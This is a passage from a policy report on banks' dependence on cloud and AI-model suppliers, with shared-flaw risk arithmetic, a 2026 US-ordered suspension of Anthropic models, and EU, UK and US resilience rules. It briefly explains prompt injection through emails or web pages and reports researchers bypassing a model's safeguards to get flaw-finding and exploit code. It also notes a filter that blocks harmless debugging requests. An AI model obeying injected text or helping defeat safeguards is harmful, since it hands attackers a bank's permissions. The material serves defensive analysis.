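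Firms are also buying more of their AI from outside suppliers, which provided 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35 to 53 percent. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own security assurances.

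The 79 percent figure shows that a few companies dominate the market, but not how much of the payment system would stop if one of them failed. It is a share of relationships, so a bank that stores old emails with a cloud provider counts the same as one that runs its ledger there. The survey is also about AI, so it may miss the contracts under which banks run ordinary systems such as mobile apps.

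OpenAI has the widest reach among model developers. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's, 35 percent used Anthropic's and 15 percent used those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because the shares for OpenAI and Google add up to 133 percent, at least 33 percent of the firms must use both. These firms already have a contract with a possible substitute, although they may have built their tools around only one of the two.

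The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives authorities a more precise instrument than a survey. It requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. For each contract, the firm records who supplies the service, whether it supports a critical or important function, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. For critical functions, the register also covers the main subcontractors. Authorities can therefore count the banks that depend on a company, including those that have no direct contract with it.

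The register will not show dependence on a whole country as clearly. The ESRB points out that every leading AI provider used by the financial sector, except the French company Mistral, has its headquarters outside the EU.

### What would stop if a supplier failed

A supplier's outage can stop its clients' services, and a flaw in its product can expose all of them at once. An intruder who breaks into the supplier may gain a way into its clients' systems. The supplier may also withdraw a product that clients use to defend themselves. Cloud providers and model developers differ most in the risk from outages.

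| | Cloud provider | AI model developer |
|---|---|---|
| An outage stops services | Apps and websites, and core systems at some banks | Mostly office work, coding help and some customer messages |
| A flaw exposes every client | Yes, if it lies in software that separates clients' data | Yes, for clients whose agents can act on what they read |
| An intruder gains a route to clients | Data, passwords and running systems | Stored requests, and whatever the clients' agents can reach |
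| Withdrawal | Would stop services until the bank had moved | Slows the search for software flaws |

The Amazon outage of October 2025 locked some people out of banking and trading apps for part of a day. A day-long OpenAI outage would do much less harm at present. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents in the 2026 survey, four-fifths had deployed them, mostly for productivity and coding. About 16 percent used them for automated messages to customers. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement, and no more than 9 percent used agents for any sensitive task, such as starting payments or executing trades, or planned to within a year.

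If a model developer failed today, staff would write their own code and emails, and customers would wait longer for answers. Payments, cash machines and settlement would probably continue at almost every firm. The disruption would be worse at a bank that had cut the staff who used to do this work by hand.

Nine percent of 105 is about nine firms, and nine small insurers would matter much less than the five biggest banks. The highly material systems that firms buy from outside may also include fraud checks. If a fraud check stops working, a bank has to choose between holding payments and releasing them unchecked. Many of these systems probably use older techniques that don't depend on OpenAI or its rivals, but a bank that doesn't understand a supplier's product in depth may not know whether it contains a rented model.

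A cloud provider keeps thousands of clients' data on shared machines and relies on software to keep that data separate. In 2021 researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, that would have let an attacker read and change the data of thousands of customers. Microsoft disabled the faulty feature within about two days, and its clients had nothing to install. A bank that waits five days for a patch to its own systems is exposed for longer.

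An attacker can hide instructions in text that an AI model reads, such as an email or a web page. If an agent follows them, the attacker can use whatever permissions the bank gave the agent. An attack that works on one bank's agent may work at every bank that uses the same model, much like a flaw in shared software. If a popular model tends to make the same coding mistake, banks that use it to write their own programs could end up with the same vulnerability even if they share no software, and no register of suppliers would reveal it.

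In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at more than 20 organisations, including US government departments. The victims' own defences did not help because the key made the hackers look like legitimate users.

An intruder would find less at a model developer than at a cloud provider, but could still find sensitive data. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A bank that uses such a model to check its software could leave a month's record of its weaknesses on the developer's computers. Keeping the data makes attacks that use the model easier to detect, but it also gives thieves more to gain from breaking into the developer.

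### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose ten banks each have a 1 percent chance of being down in a given week, and that their failures are independent. The chance that three particular banks are down while the other seven work is 0.01³ × 0.99⁷. There are 120 ways to choose three banks out of ten, so the chance that exactly three are down is about 0.011 percent. Including weeks in which four or more are down barely changes the result.

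Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from a flaw in a shared supplier that takes down all ten banks in 0.5 percent of weeks. Each bank is still down in about 1 percent of weeks, but the chance that at least three are down in the same week rises to about 0.50 percent.

| | Weeks with three or more banks down | About once every |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 1 percent each | 0.011 percent | 170 years |
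| Half of the 1 percent comes from a shared flaw | 0.50 percent | 4 years |
| Independent risk of 3 percent each | 0.28 percent | 7 years |

In the last row, AI triples the number of successful attacks, but attackers still strike banks one at a time. Three or more banks are down together less often than in the middle row, where the total number of failures has not risen.

Even a small shared part makes joint failures more common. If it makes up a twentieth of each bank's risk, three or more banks are down in about 0.06 percent of weeks, five times the figure for independent failures. A flaw that hits only some banks can still take down several at once. If it gives each bank an even chance of going down, at least three of the ten fail together about 95 percent of the times it strikes.

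The example also shows the limits of improving each bank separately. In the middle row, the figure would stay at 0.50 percent even if banks removed all of their own independent risk. It would fall only if a failure at the supplier became less likely or less damaging.

These risks are invented, and the threshold of three banks out of ten is arbitrary. The calculation also does not account for the size of the banks or the length of the outage, and three small banks that are down for an hour do not threaten anyone else. A widespread flaw does not necessarily bring down everyone who has it, either. In the case of PHP2Shell, attackers mostly failed to exploit the flaw.

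### Are the large providers safer than the banks?

A small bank that moves from an old server room to a large cloud provider probably becomes safer, so it would be odd for a regulator to stop it. Cloud companies employ far more security specialists than most banks can, and they can repair their own systems without waiting for a supplier. Most lenders in the ECB's latest review had weaknesses in cyber and IT risk.

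Suppose the move cuts each bank's weekly risk of an outage from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, but all ten banks move to the same provider and fail together. The average number of bank outages per year falls from about five to about one, so customers are better off. But the chance that three or more banks are down in the same week rises to 0.2 percent, about 18 times what it was before. To avoid that increase, the provider would have to fail 88 times less often than each bank did before the move.

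The objection is right about each bank but can still be wrong about the system. A few more separate failures are tolerable if the shopper has a second card that works and the shop's bank is still running, but simultaneous failures that leave the shopper no way to pay are much worse than their number suggests. A supervisor who looks at one bank at a time would miss this difference and approve all ten moves.

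A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping its regions, or groups of data centres, separate. Suppose the ten banks use five regions, two banks in each, and each region fails independently in 0.2 percent of weeks. One regional failure then takes down only two banks, and three or more are down only when at least two regions fail in the same week. This happens in about 0.004 percent of weeks, compared with 0.011 percent for ten independent banks, and each bank still fails only a fifth as often as it did before.

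The Amazon outage gives this some support, since the fault struck one region and customers with copies elsewhere could use them. However, an attack might affect several regions at once. Regions usually run the same software, and a stolen master key or a bad update sent everywhere would affect them all. Microsoft's stolen key shows that a company with excellent engineers can still lose something that matters to all its clients. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented that intrusion.

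Separate regions therefore help a lot against accidents but less against a capable attacker. They also help only if banks spread out across them, and a bank choosing a region for its own convenience has no particular reason to consider where its competitors are.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government inadvertently showed banks what it means to lose a defence. Anthropic had already limited a preview of Mythos to roughly 200 organisations (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for finding and fixing flaws.

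Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor lapse, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, the order took little away from attackers, who could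 use the other models.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from the next day. The ESRB's July note still describes Anthropic's access as revoked, which makes the suspension seem longer than it was.

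European defenders did wait longer for the stronger model. Constantin reports that the order had cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after months of negotiation. Techzine reported that Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

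| | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | All users of both models; some early testers kept the older preview |
| Duration against the settlement deadline | About 18 days for Fable 5, two weeks or more for Mythos 5; no payments depended on them |
| Substitute | Anthropic's older models, and rivals' models |
| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | None known |

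By these measures the suspension was mild. ENISA also had access to one of OpenAI's specialised cyber models before it received Mythos 5. But a defensive tool is valuable because it finds flaws before attackers can, so time without access should be compared with the defender's head start, not with outages. If that head start lasts about four months, as it did with the original Mythos on simpler tasks, the 18-day suspension equals about 15 percent of it, and ENISA's three-month wait about 75 percent.

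That calculation probably overstates the loss, because defenders could keep using weaker models and had plenty of known flaws to fix in the meantime. Many banks were short of people to install patches, not of models to find more flaws.

The suspension also showed that a second supplier may offer less protection than it seems to. In the same month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. Suppose a bank uses two American developers, and each has a 2 percent chance in any month of having to withdraw its model. If the risks are independent, the bank loses both models at once about once in 200 years. If half of each developer's risk comes from government orders that cover both companies, the bank loses both about once in eight years.

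Renting Fable 5 through a different cloud would not have helped either. Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fable 5 became unavailable from all of them.

Only models that a bank has downloaded cannot be withdrawn, so open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 make a sensible reserve for defensive work, even if they are weaker than the best American ones. The bank would have to run and secure the model itself, and check that a model from an unfamiliar developer was safe to use on the bank's code.

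Some members of the European Parliament called the American power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). BNP Paribas is working with Mistral on a European alternative to Mythos (The Next Web, *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*). The British trade body techUK argues instead that sovereignty rests on control and choice (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). On that view, a bank that can switch between several foreign suppliers could be better placed than one tied to a single domestic supplier. The events of June weaken this argument when the foreign suppliers all answer to the same government.

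Banks can lose some use of a model even when it isn't withdrawn. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. Requests from a bank's engineers trying to repair a flaw are hard for such a filter to tell apart from those of someone trying to exploit it.

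### Who oversees the providers

Authorities in the EU and the UK now supervise some technology suppliers directly. In the EU, national authorities collected the registers that DORA requires and passed them to the three European supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets. On 18 November 2025 these supervisors named the first 19 critical providers. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as data suppliers such as Bloomberg, data-centre operators such as Equinix, and telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom.

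One of the three supervisors takes the lead for each provider. It can demand information, inspect the provider, recommend changes, and fine the provider for refusing to cooperate with its enquiries. The provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the provider. This threat is less credible for a dominant cloud provider, because ordering every bank to leave it would cause the disruption that the rules are meant to prevent.

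The UK's shorter list has four companies, the local or regional arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA have jointly overseen them since 13 July 2026. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation. The four must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and clients informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for their own contracts and contingency plans.

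The British rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bound no company until the Treasury named one 18 months later. The Amazon outage of October 2025 happened during that time. A duty to communicate with clients might have made Amazon better prepared for the trouble at its support centre that day.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US banking regulators can examine the services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The power covers many firms, and regulators don't have to designate them first. But regulators don't publish their findings, so outsiders learn little from the examinations. The credit union regulator lost a similar power at the end of 2001 and has repeatedly asked Congress to restore it. Credit unions' suppliers, such as TruStage, therefore aren't subject to that kind of examination.

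The US government has acted more forcefully on AI models, though for reasons of national security. It lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary said the government could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms protect the United States from misuse of the models but do not guarantee that banks, American or foreign, will keep access to them.

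Neither the EU nor the UK list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google and Microsoft are listed for their cloud services, and some of the oversight may extend to models they sell as part of those services. The FCA states that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Oversight could therefore address a cloud provider's failure to deliver a model, but could hardly address a developer's decision to withdraw one on its government's orders.

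The lists also have gaps unrelated to AI. Neither includes CrowdStrike or ION, although both companies have caused the kind of shared failure that worries regulators. Software running on a bank's own computers can do as much damage as a cloud service, and a specialist supplier can matter more to derivatives markets than its size suggests. Regulators can add companies, and the UK authorities expect their list to change.

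An outage at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably not stop payments today, so the case for regulators to treat them like cloud providers is weak. The better arguments for doing so concern what an intruder could steal from them and the work of AI agents, which could change that conclusion within a year or two. The Bank of England has told Members of Parliament that its AI Consortium, a forum of officials and industry, is studying concentration among outside model providers.

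Firms now report how many AI systems they have and who supplies them. In its next survey, the Bank could also ask them which services would stop by the end of the day if their main model developer went offline that morning, and whether they had ever tried working without it. The Bank could weight the answers by the value of payments each firm sends. If firms that together send a tenth of British payments could not send them without the same developer, that developer would belong on the Treasury's list, whatever its market share.

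## Operational-resilience rules for banks in the EU, the UK and the US

Authorities now oversee some suppliers directly, but banks are still responsible to their customers and supervisors when a supplier fails. The EU sets detailed procedures for banks to follow. UK rules focus on how long customers can tolerate losing a service and leave more of the method to the bank. The US has a short binding rule on reporting incidents and covers most other matters through guidance and examinations.

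### What DORA requires of a bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies. It makes a bank's board responsible for technology risk. The board must approve a framework for detecting threats and responding to incidents (Linklaters, 2026). The bank must list the systems behind its critical functions, keep backups and set a target time for restoring each function. When it restores a backup on its own machines, they must be separate from those that failed, in case an intruder still has access to the failed ones.

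The bank must report a major incident to its national authority. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious break-in that could cause loss of data or crosses two other thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime or more than 10 percent of the service's clients affected. Accidents can therefore count too. The first notification is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first, and a final report on the causes within a month after that.

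EU banks must test the systems behind their critical functions every year. Banks that the authorities select must also let specialists attack their live systems at least every three years. Researchers first study who might attack the bank and how. A "red team" then spends at least 12 weeks trying to get in and reach critical functions, while only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together. The largest euro area banks must use outside testers.

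DORA also specifies what a bank's contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract has to state where the supplier keeps the data, how the bank gets it back and what help the supplier gives in an incident. For critical functions, the bank needs rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. A legal minimum helps small banks, which may struggle to negotiate these terms with a global cloud company. However, a right to leave is of little use if no other supplier can take over in time.

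### Impact tolerances in the UK

UK rules that have applied in full since 31 March 2025 require banks to identify their important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the bank's soundness or financial stability. Processing wage payments is one such service, while the database that stores the payment instructions only supports it.

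For each service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, which must include a length of time. It then maps the people, buildings, technology and suppliers that the service needs, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance during severe but plausible disruptions. The British rules apply whatever the cause of the disruption, including a flooded office or a sick workforce, whereas DORA deals with technology.

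This approach gives engineers a reason to repair the systems customers need first, and a bank can't comply just by completing a list of procedures. But each bank sets its own tolerance, and a generous one is easier to meet. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and the FCA can challenge a bank's tolerance. The Financial Policy Committee's end-of-day deadline for critical payments also limits how generous a tolerance a large bank can plausibly set.

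### Notification and guidance in the US

A US bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted its services, or is reasonably likely to. The rule took effect in 2022 and requires no standard form, so a bank can report by telephone. A company that provides services to banks must tell the affected banks as soon as possible once it determines that a disruption has lasted, or is likely to last, four hours or more.

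In the US, guidance covers most of what binding rules do not. In 2020 federal regulators published sound practices for the largest banks, which include setting a "tolerance for disruption". This resembles the British impact tolerance but has no equivalent legal force. Their 2023 guidance describes how a bank should choose suppliers, monitor them and end the relationship. Examiners can still press a bank to follow guidance, so it matters more in practice than its legal status suggests.

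An older US document asks for faster recovery. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators asked firms with a significant role in critical markets to plan to resume clearing and settlement on the same business day, with a target of four hours. The target for core clearing and settlement organisations was two hours. Regulators treated a share of about 5 percent of a critical market as significant, so they expected more of firms whose failure could do more harm.

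### One bank, three sets of deadlines

Suppose that at 6 a.m. on a Tuesday, staff at a large bank notice that outgoing payments are failing. At 10 a.m. they conclude that an intruder has locked the payment database. They disconnect it, start entering the largest payments by hand and call a firm to check whether the intruder has gone. The bank's self-imposed 24-hour tolerance for payment disruption has legal significance only in the UK. The database works again at noon on Thursday.

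| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | 24-hour limit starts | | |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Bank classifies the incident as major; four-hour limit starts | Bank calls the PRA and the FCA | 36-hour limit starts |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | First notification due | | |
| Tuesday, close of payments | | Many payments miss the end-of-day deadline | |
| Wednesday, 6 a.m. | | Bank exceeds its tolerance | |
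| Wednesday, 10 p.m. | | | Notification due |
| Thursday, noon | Bank reports that service is back | Bank updates both regulators | |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Second report due at the latest | | |
| About a month later | Final report due | Regulators may ask why the bank exceeded its tolerance | |

UK banks have no fixed deadline in hours for reporting serious incidents because long-standing rules require them to tell their regulators immediately. In December 2024 the regulators proposed requiring a standard first report within 24 hours. In the EU, the national authority passes a large bank's notification to the European Central Bank (ECB), and the bank must also tell customers whose money the incident affects.

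US banks have 36 hours to report an incident, and Fedwire closes twice before that deadline. If a large bank used all 36 hours, the Federal Reserve would not know for two business days why its payments had stopped, and the bank would lose the chance to ask for Fedwire to stay open late. Few banks would wait that long, so the deadline mainly matters for a bank that would rather not report. BNY asked for late opening the day after the ICBC attack.

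None of the reports goes to the banks awaiting payment. Those banks would notice the missing payments by mid-morning and have to guess the cause, just when hoarding cash might begin. A regulator that learns of the incident at 2 p.m. can warn them, but the reporting deadlines do not require it to. The deadlines also stay the same if one intruder hits ten banks, although the authorities would then need the information much sooner.

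### What testers find when they attack

The UK has tested its financial firms with simulated attacks on live systems since 2014, under the CBEST programme. The 2025 tests covered 13 firms and market infrastructures, and the testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test (Bank of England, *2025 CBEST Thematic*, 2025).

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Testers exploited unpatched or badly configured systems and weak passwords, some of which staff had stored in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities. Administrator accounts had more access than they needed, and some firms had not separated test systems from live ones. Poorly tuned alarms gave several firms little warning in the early stages of an attack.

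The same firms had scored themselves on how well they gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they exceeded their own targets in every category. A firm can be good at intelligence and still have poor password habits, but these results are a reason for regulators to prefer simulated attacks by outsiders to questionnaires where they have the choice.

Skilled testers had weeks to work on these important institutions, so a tactic that succeeded in a test would not necessarily have let a criminal stop payments. The published findings also omit how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. However, they suggest that attackers often do not need a new flaw found by an advanced AI model, and that a firm can remove many of the easiest routes with measures that have been standard advice for years.

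The long gap between tests is a bigger problem than the small number of tests. A European bank that finished its three-yearly test in early 2026 might not face another until 2029, and its testers did not have the AI models announced in April 2026. Authorities can shorten the interval. They could also ask for a smaller repeat test, limited to the attack routes that succeeded last time and any tools that have appeared since.

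### The response in 2026

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI on 15 May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), they told firms to make sure boards understood the threat, fix flaws faster and at larger scale, manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, and prepare to recover quickly. They also told firms to consider whether they had suitable insurance. The FCA later reviewed how several firms were responding and warned that frontier models might expose weaknesses in their existing arrangements (Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*).

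In a letter of 7 July to the chief executives of the large banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the ECB asked for action plans by 31 October, with responsibilities, resources and dates that it could check. There are 110 of these banks, according to OODA Loop's *Top banking watchdogs issue stark warning over AI-driven cyber attacks*. They include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

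Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told banks to start with systems exposed to the internet and then move to cloud and internal systems. She said they should prepare for more frequent patches, watch more closely for intruders, and find out whether their suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, she wanted banks to replace technology that its makers no longer support and to divide their networks so that one break-in does not expose every system. She also told them to fix weaknesses supervisors had already found, including those found in the 2024 stress test.

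The letter created no new law. Buch based the request on DORA, which she described as still valid. To let banks concentrate on the request, the ECB postponed a questionnaire and said it would consider, case by case, rescheduling inspections or follow-up work on unrelated findings. Supervisors seldom admit that their requests take up the same engineers' time, and this concession may prove as useful as the plans.

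There is little published reaction to the plans so far. Buch said on 7 December that the ECB was assessing them and would share its findings with the banks (EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026)). The ECB has promised to compare all the plans, which could reveal risks no single bank can see, such as 40 banks relying on the same supplier to patch the same program first.

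US regulators moved more slowly. At the end of May they had set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 2026). By October regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were paying closer attention to banks' recovery plans and suppliers (IBTimes UK, *Regulators Ramp up Scrutiny on Banks*, 2026). Buch's letter also pointed banks to advice from Singapore, Canada and Australia. In September the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed the policy responses.

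*Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that banks and insurers were advised in November to make their boards responsible for cyber security. This adds little for EU banks, because DORA already gives their boards that responsibility. Boards can approve bigger budgets, but they have little control over how quickly suppliers fix their software.

*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) describes calls made in December for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The call for quick answers is fair, because banks had four months to write plans and the ECB then needed more time to read them, while attackers could exploit some flaws within a day. The ECB could publish a short list of the most useful measures from the first plans it reads and leave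 the full comparison for later.

Financial supervisors have limited power over how quickly software makers fix vulnerabilities, because they do not supervise most of those companies. A bank can demand faster fixes in its contracts, but one bank has little influence over a company with millions of customers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act directly requires makers of digital products to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027.

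### Patching quickly or carefully

DORA requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their systems. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request and make it. Poorly tested changes can disrupt a bank for months. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform after inadequate testing, which disrupted its branches, telephone banking and online accounts. Normal service did not fully return until that December, and in 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million.

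System failures made up more than half of the major incidents that EU financial firms reported, and cybersecurity incidents made up 10 percent, according to CeFPro Connect. A bank that abandoned its controls in order to keep out intruders could therefore easily cause more outages than it prevented.

But testing leaves a known flaw open for longer. Suppose that four days of testing cut the chance that a patch causes a serious outage from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, and that a successful attack would do ten times as much harm as the outage. Skipping the tests would then be less harmful on average if the chance of a successful attack through the flaw is above about 0.05 percent a day.

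The figures are invented, but the daily risk varies widely between systems. It could be far above the break-even point for a web server with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and is probably well below it for a ledger that no outside computer can reach. A bank should therefore patch the web server quickly and test the ledger's patch before installing it, which is roughly what Buch asked for when she put exposed systems first.

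DORA's technical rules let a bank make an emergency change first and assess and approve it afterwards. But banks designed these procedures for rare events. If urgent patches arrive every day, the emergency route becomes the normal one, and the staff who review changes afterwards build up a backlog. Banco de España (2026) also saw a need for more agile decisions at banks, and uncertainty about the technical quality of hurried fixes.

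In his August letter to the G20, Bailey expected trouble if change, testing and recovery processes could not adapt to faster patching (Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). Banks can adapt partly by making fewer other changes. HSBC has put non-mandatory system changes on hold until the end of 2026 and moved all available technology staff to cyber defence (EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026)). The pause frees testers for patches and removes a common cause of accidents. But it can't last indefinitely, because the postponed work may include replacing the old systems that are hardest to patch.

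Banks also need to know how supervisors will judge an honest mistake. Supervisors will question a bank that patches slowly and gets hacked, but also one that patches quickly and causes an outage. The ECB and the British authorities have asked for both speed and stability without saying which takes priority. Managers who fear blame will tend to follow the usual procedure because they can document it. The FCA has already removed a similar fear about which payments to send first. Supervisors could likewise say in advance that they will not penalise a bank for an outage caused by a reasonable emergency patch, provided the bank kept a tested way to undo it.

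### The harm a bank does not pay for

Even a bank that follows all these rules may protect itself less than the financial system needs. A bank weighs the cost of security against its own losses from an attack, and has little reason to count the losses of a builder who can't pay a supplier or of another bank that runs short of cash. Economists call such costs to others externalities, and Kashyap and Wetherilt applied the idea to cyberattacks in *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk* (2019).

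Suppose a second recovery system costs €15 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a week-long outage from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the outage would cost the bank €1 billion, the system saves the bank an average of €10 million a year, so a bank that counts only its own losses would not buy it. If the outage would also cost other firms and households €4 billion, the total saving is €50 million a year. The system is then well worth its cost, but most of the benefit goes to firms and households that do not pay for it.

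Kashyap and Wetherilt concluded that regulators should assume some attacks will succeed and require firms to plan for long, system-wide disruptions. Adrian and colleagues see firms' limited incentives to manage cyber risk as a reason for governments to intervene.

Banks already have strong reasons to avoid a long outage, since they would lose customers and pay compensation, as TSB did. These costs make banks spend on security, but would close the gap completely only if banks paid for all the harm an outage causes. A counterparty that had to borrow overnight because a payment was late will rarely recover the full cost. Euro-area banks that had lagged behind also increased their spending sharply once the ECB announced its stress test, which suggests that their own interests had not been enough.

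Existing rules take some account of the harm a bank's outage does to others. DORA requires banks to consider the effect on markets when they set recovery targets, and British banks must consider financial stability when they set tolerances for disruption. But each bank makes the judgement itself, without seeing who depends on its payments. Two banks could choose a one-day tolerance even if one sends a tenth of the country's payments and the other a thousandth. A one-day outage would delay a hundred times as much money at the larger bank.

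The ESRB concluded in its warning that entities could not defend themselves adequately by acting alone, and called for a coordinated response that includes AI companies, software makers and authorities. The three European supervisory authorities, however, described DORA and the EU's AI Act as a solid foundation. Both can be right, because common minimum standards make each bank harder to break into but set no stricter deadline for the largest senders of payments than for anyone else.

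Supervisors could use existing technology to set the shortest recovery times for the banks whose outages would harm the most other banks. Central banks already hold the payment records that Eisenbach and colleagues used to estimate how many banks would run short of liquidity if one stopped sending payments, and they could run the same calculation for every large bank. US regulators did a simple version of this two decades ago with their 5 percent threshold. A modern version should also cover foreign branches, which are important to payments.

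## Emergency tools: central-bank lending, fallback systems, data vaults and capital

If the most important banks recovered faster, an attack would do less harm, but some outages would still last too long. Authorities would then need tools that work after attackers have got in.

The ESRB reviewed these tools in two reports, both titled *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience*. The 2023 report covers financial tools, such as central-bank loans, deposit insurance and capital buffers. The 2024 report covers operational tools, such as backup payment systems and protected copies of data.

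Both reports describe three layers of defence: banks try to keep intruders out, they recover if an intruder gets in, and authorities step in if recovery is too slow. The 2023 report concluded that financial tools can help while the central bank, the payment systems and some commercial banks still work. If most of them are down, authorities can do little except keep small everyday payments going.

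| Tool | Main channel | Who controls it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-bank lending | Financial | Central banks | Banks borrowed after the attack on the Fedwire supplier |
| Longer settlement hours | Operational and financial | Operators of payment and settlement systems | Fedwire and TARGET stayed open late |
| Deposit insurance and guarantees | Confidence | Deposit insurers and governments | No payout for a cyberattack in the EU by 2023 |
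| Public statements | Confidence | Banks and authorities | Authorities reassured the public after ION and TARGET |
| Trading halts | Financial | Exchanges and market regulators | Common after sharp price falls |
| Contingency payment systems | Operational | Central banks, card schemes, governments | Norway in 2022, TARGET in 2025 |
| Data vaults | Operational and confidence | Banks, under a shared standard | No known restoration after an attack |
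| Bare-metal rebuild and stand-in facility | Operational | Banks and the Bank of England | Options under consideration |
| Release of capital buffers | Financial | Macroprudential authorities | No known release for a cyberattack |

### Lending and longer hours

A bank that runs short because a payment has not arrived can borrow from the central bank until the payment arrives. This lending also reassures other lenders. After the attack on the Fedwire supplier, the Federal Reserve's ordinary lending facility was enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion through the same facility in a single day.

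The ESRB identified several ways central-bank lending could fail in a cyberattack. Most central banks lend mainly to banks, so they can't directly help a pension fund that is waiting for cash. In 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers, but designed it for severe stress in the government bond market. A central bank may also lack the right currency. If a euro-area bank is short of dollars, the ECB has to obtain them from the Federal Reserve under a standing agreement.

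An attacker may have destroyed the data that a central bank needs to check a borrower's solvency and value its collateral, as in the Bank Y scenario. Emergency lending also takes longer if the borrower has not prepared or if many banks apply at once. Banks can shorten the delay by lodging collateral at the central bank in advance.

Longer settlement hours are cheaper and quicker to arrange. According to the ESRB, some exchanges and clearing houses gave firms more time for clearing and reporting after the ION attack. An extension works only if the repair is finished that night, and it delays overnight processing even at banks the attack did not affect. It also can't move deadlines abroad, so a bank that receives its euros at 11 p.m. in Frankfurt has already missed a payment due that day in Tokyo.

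### Guarantees and public statements

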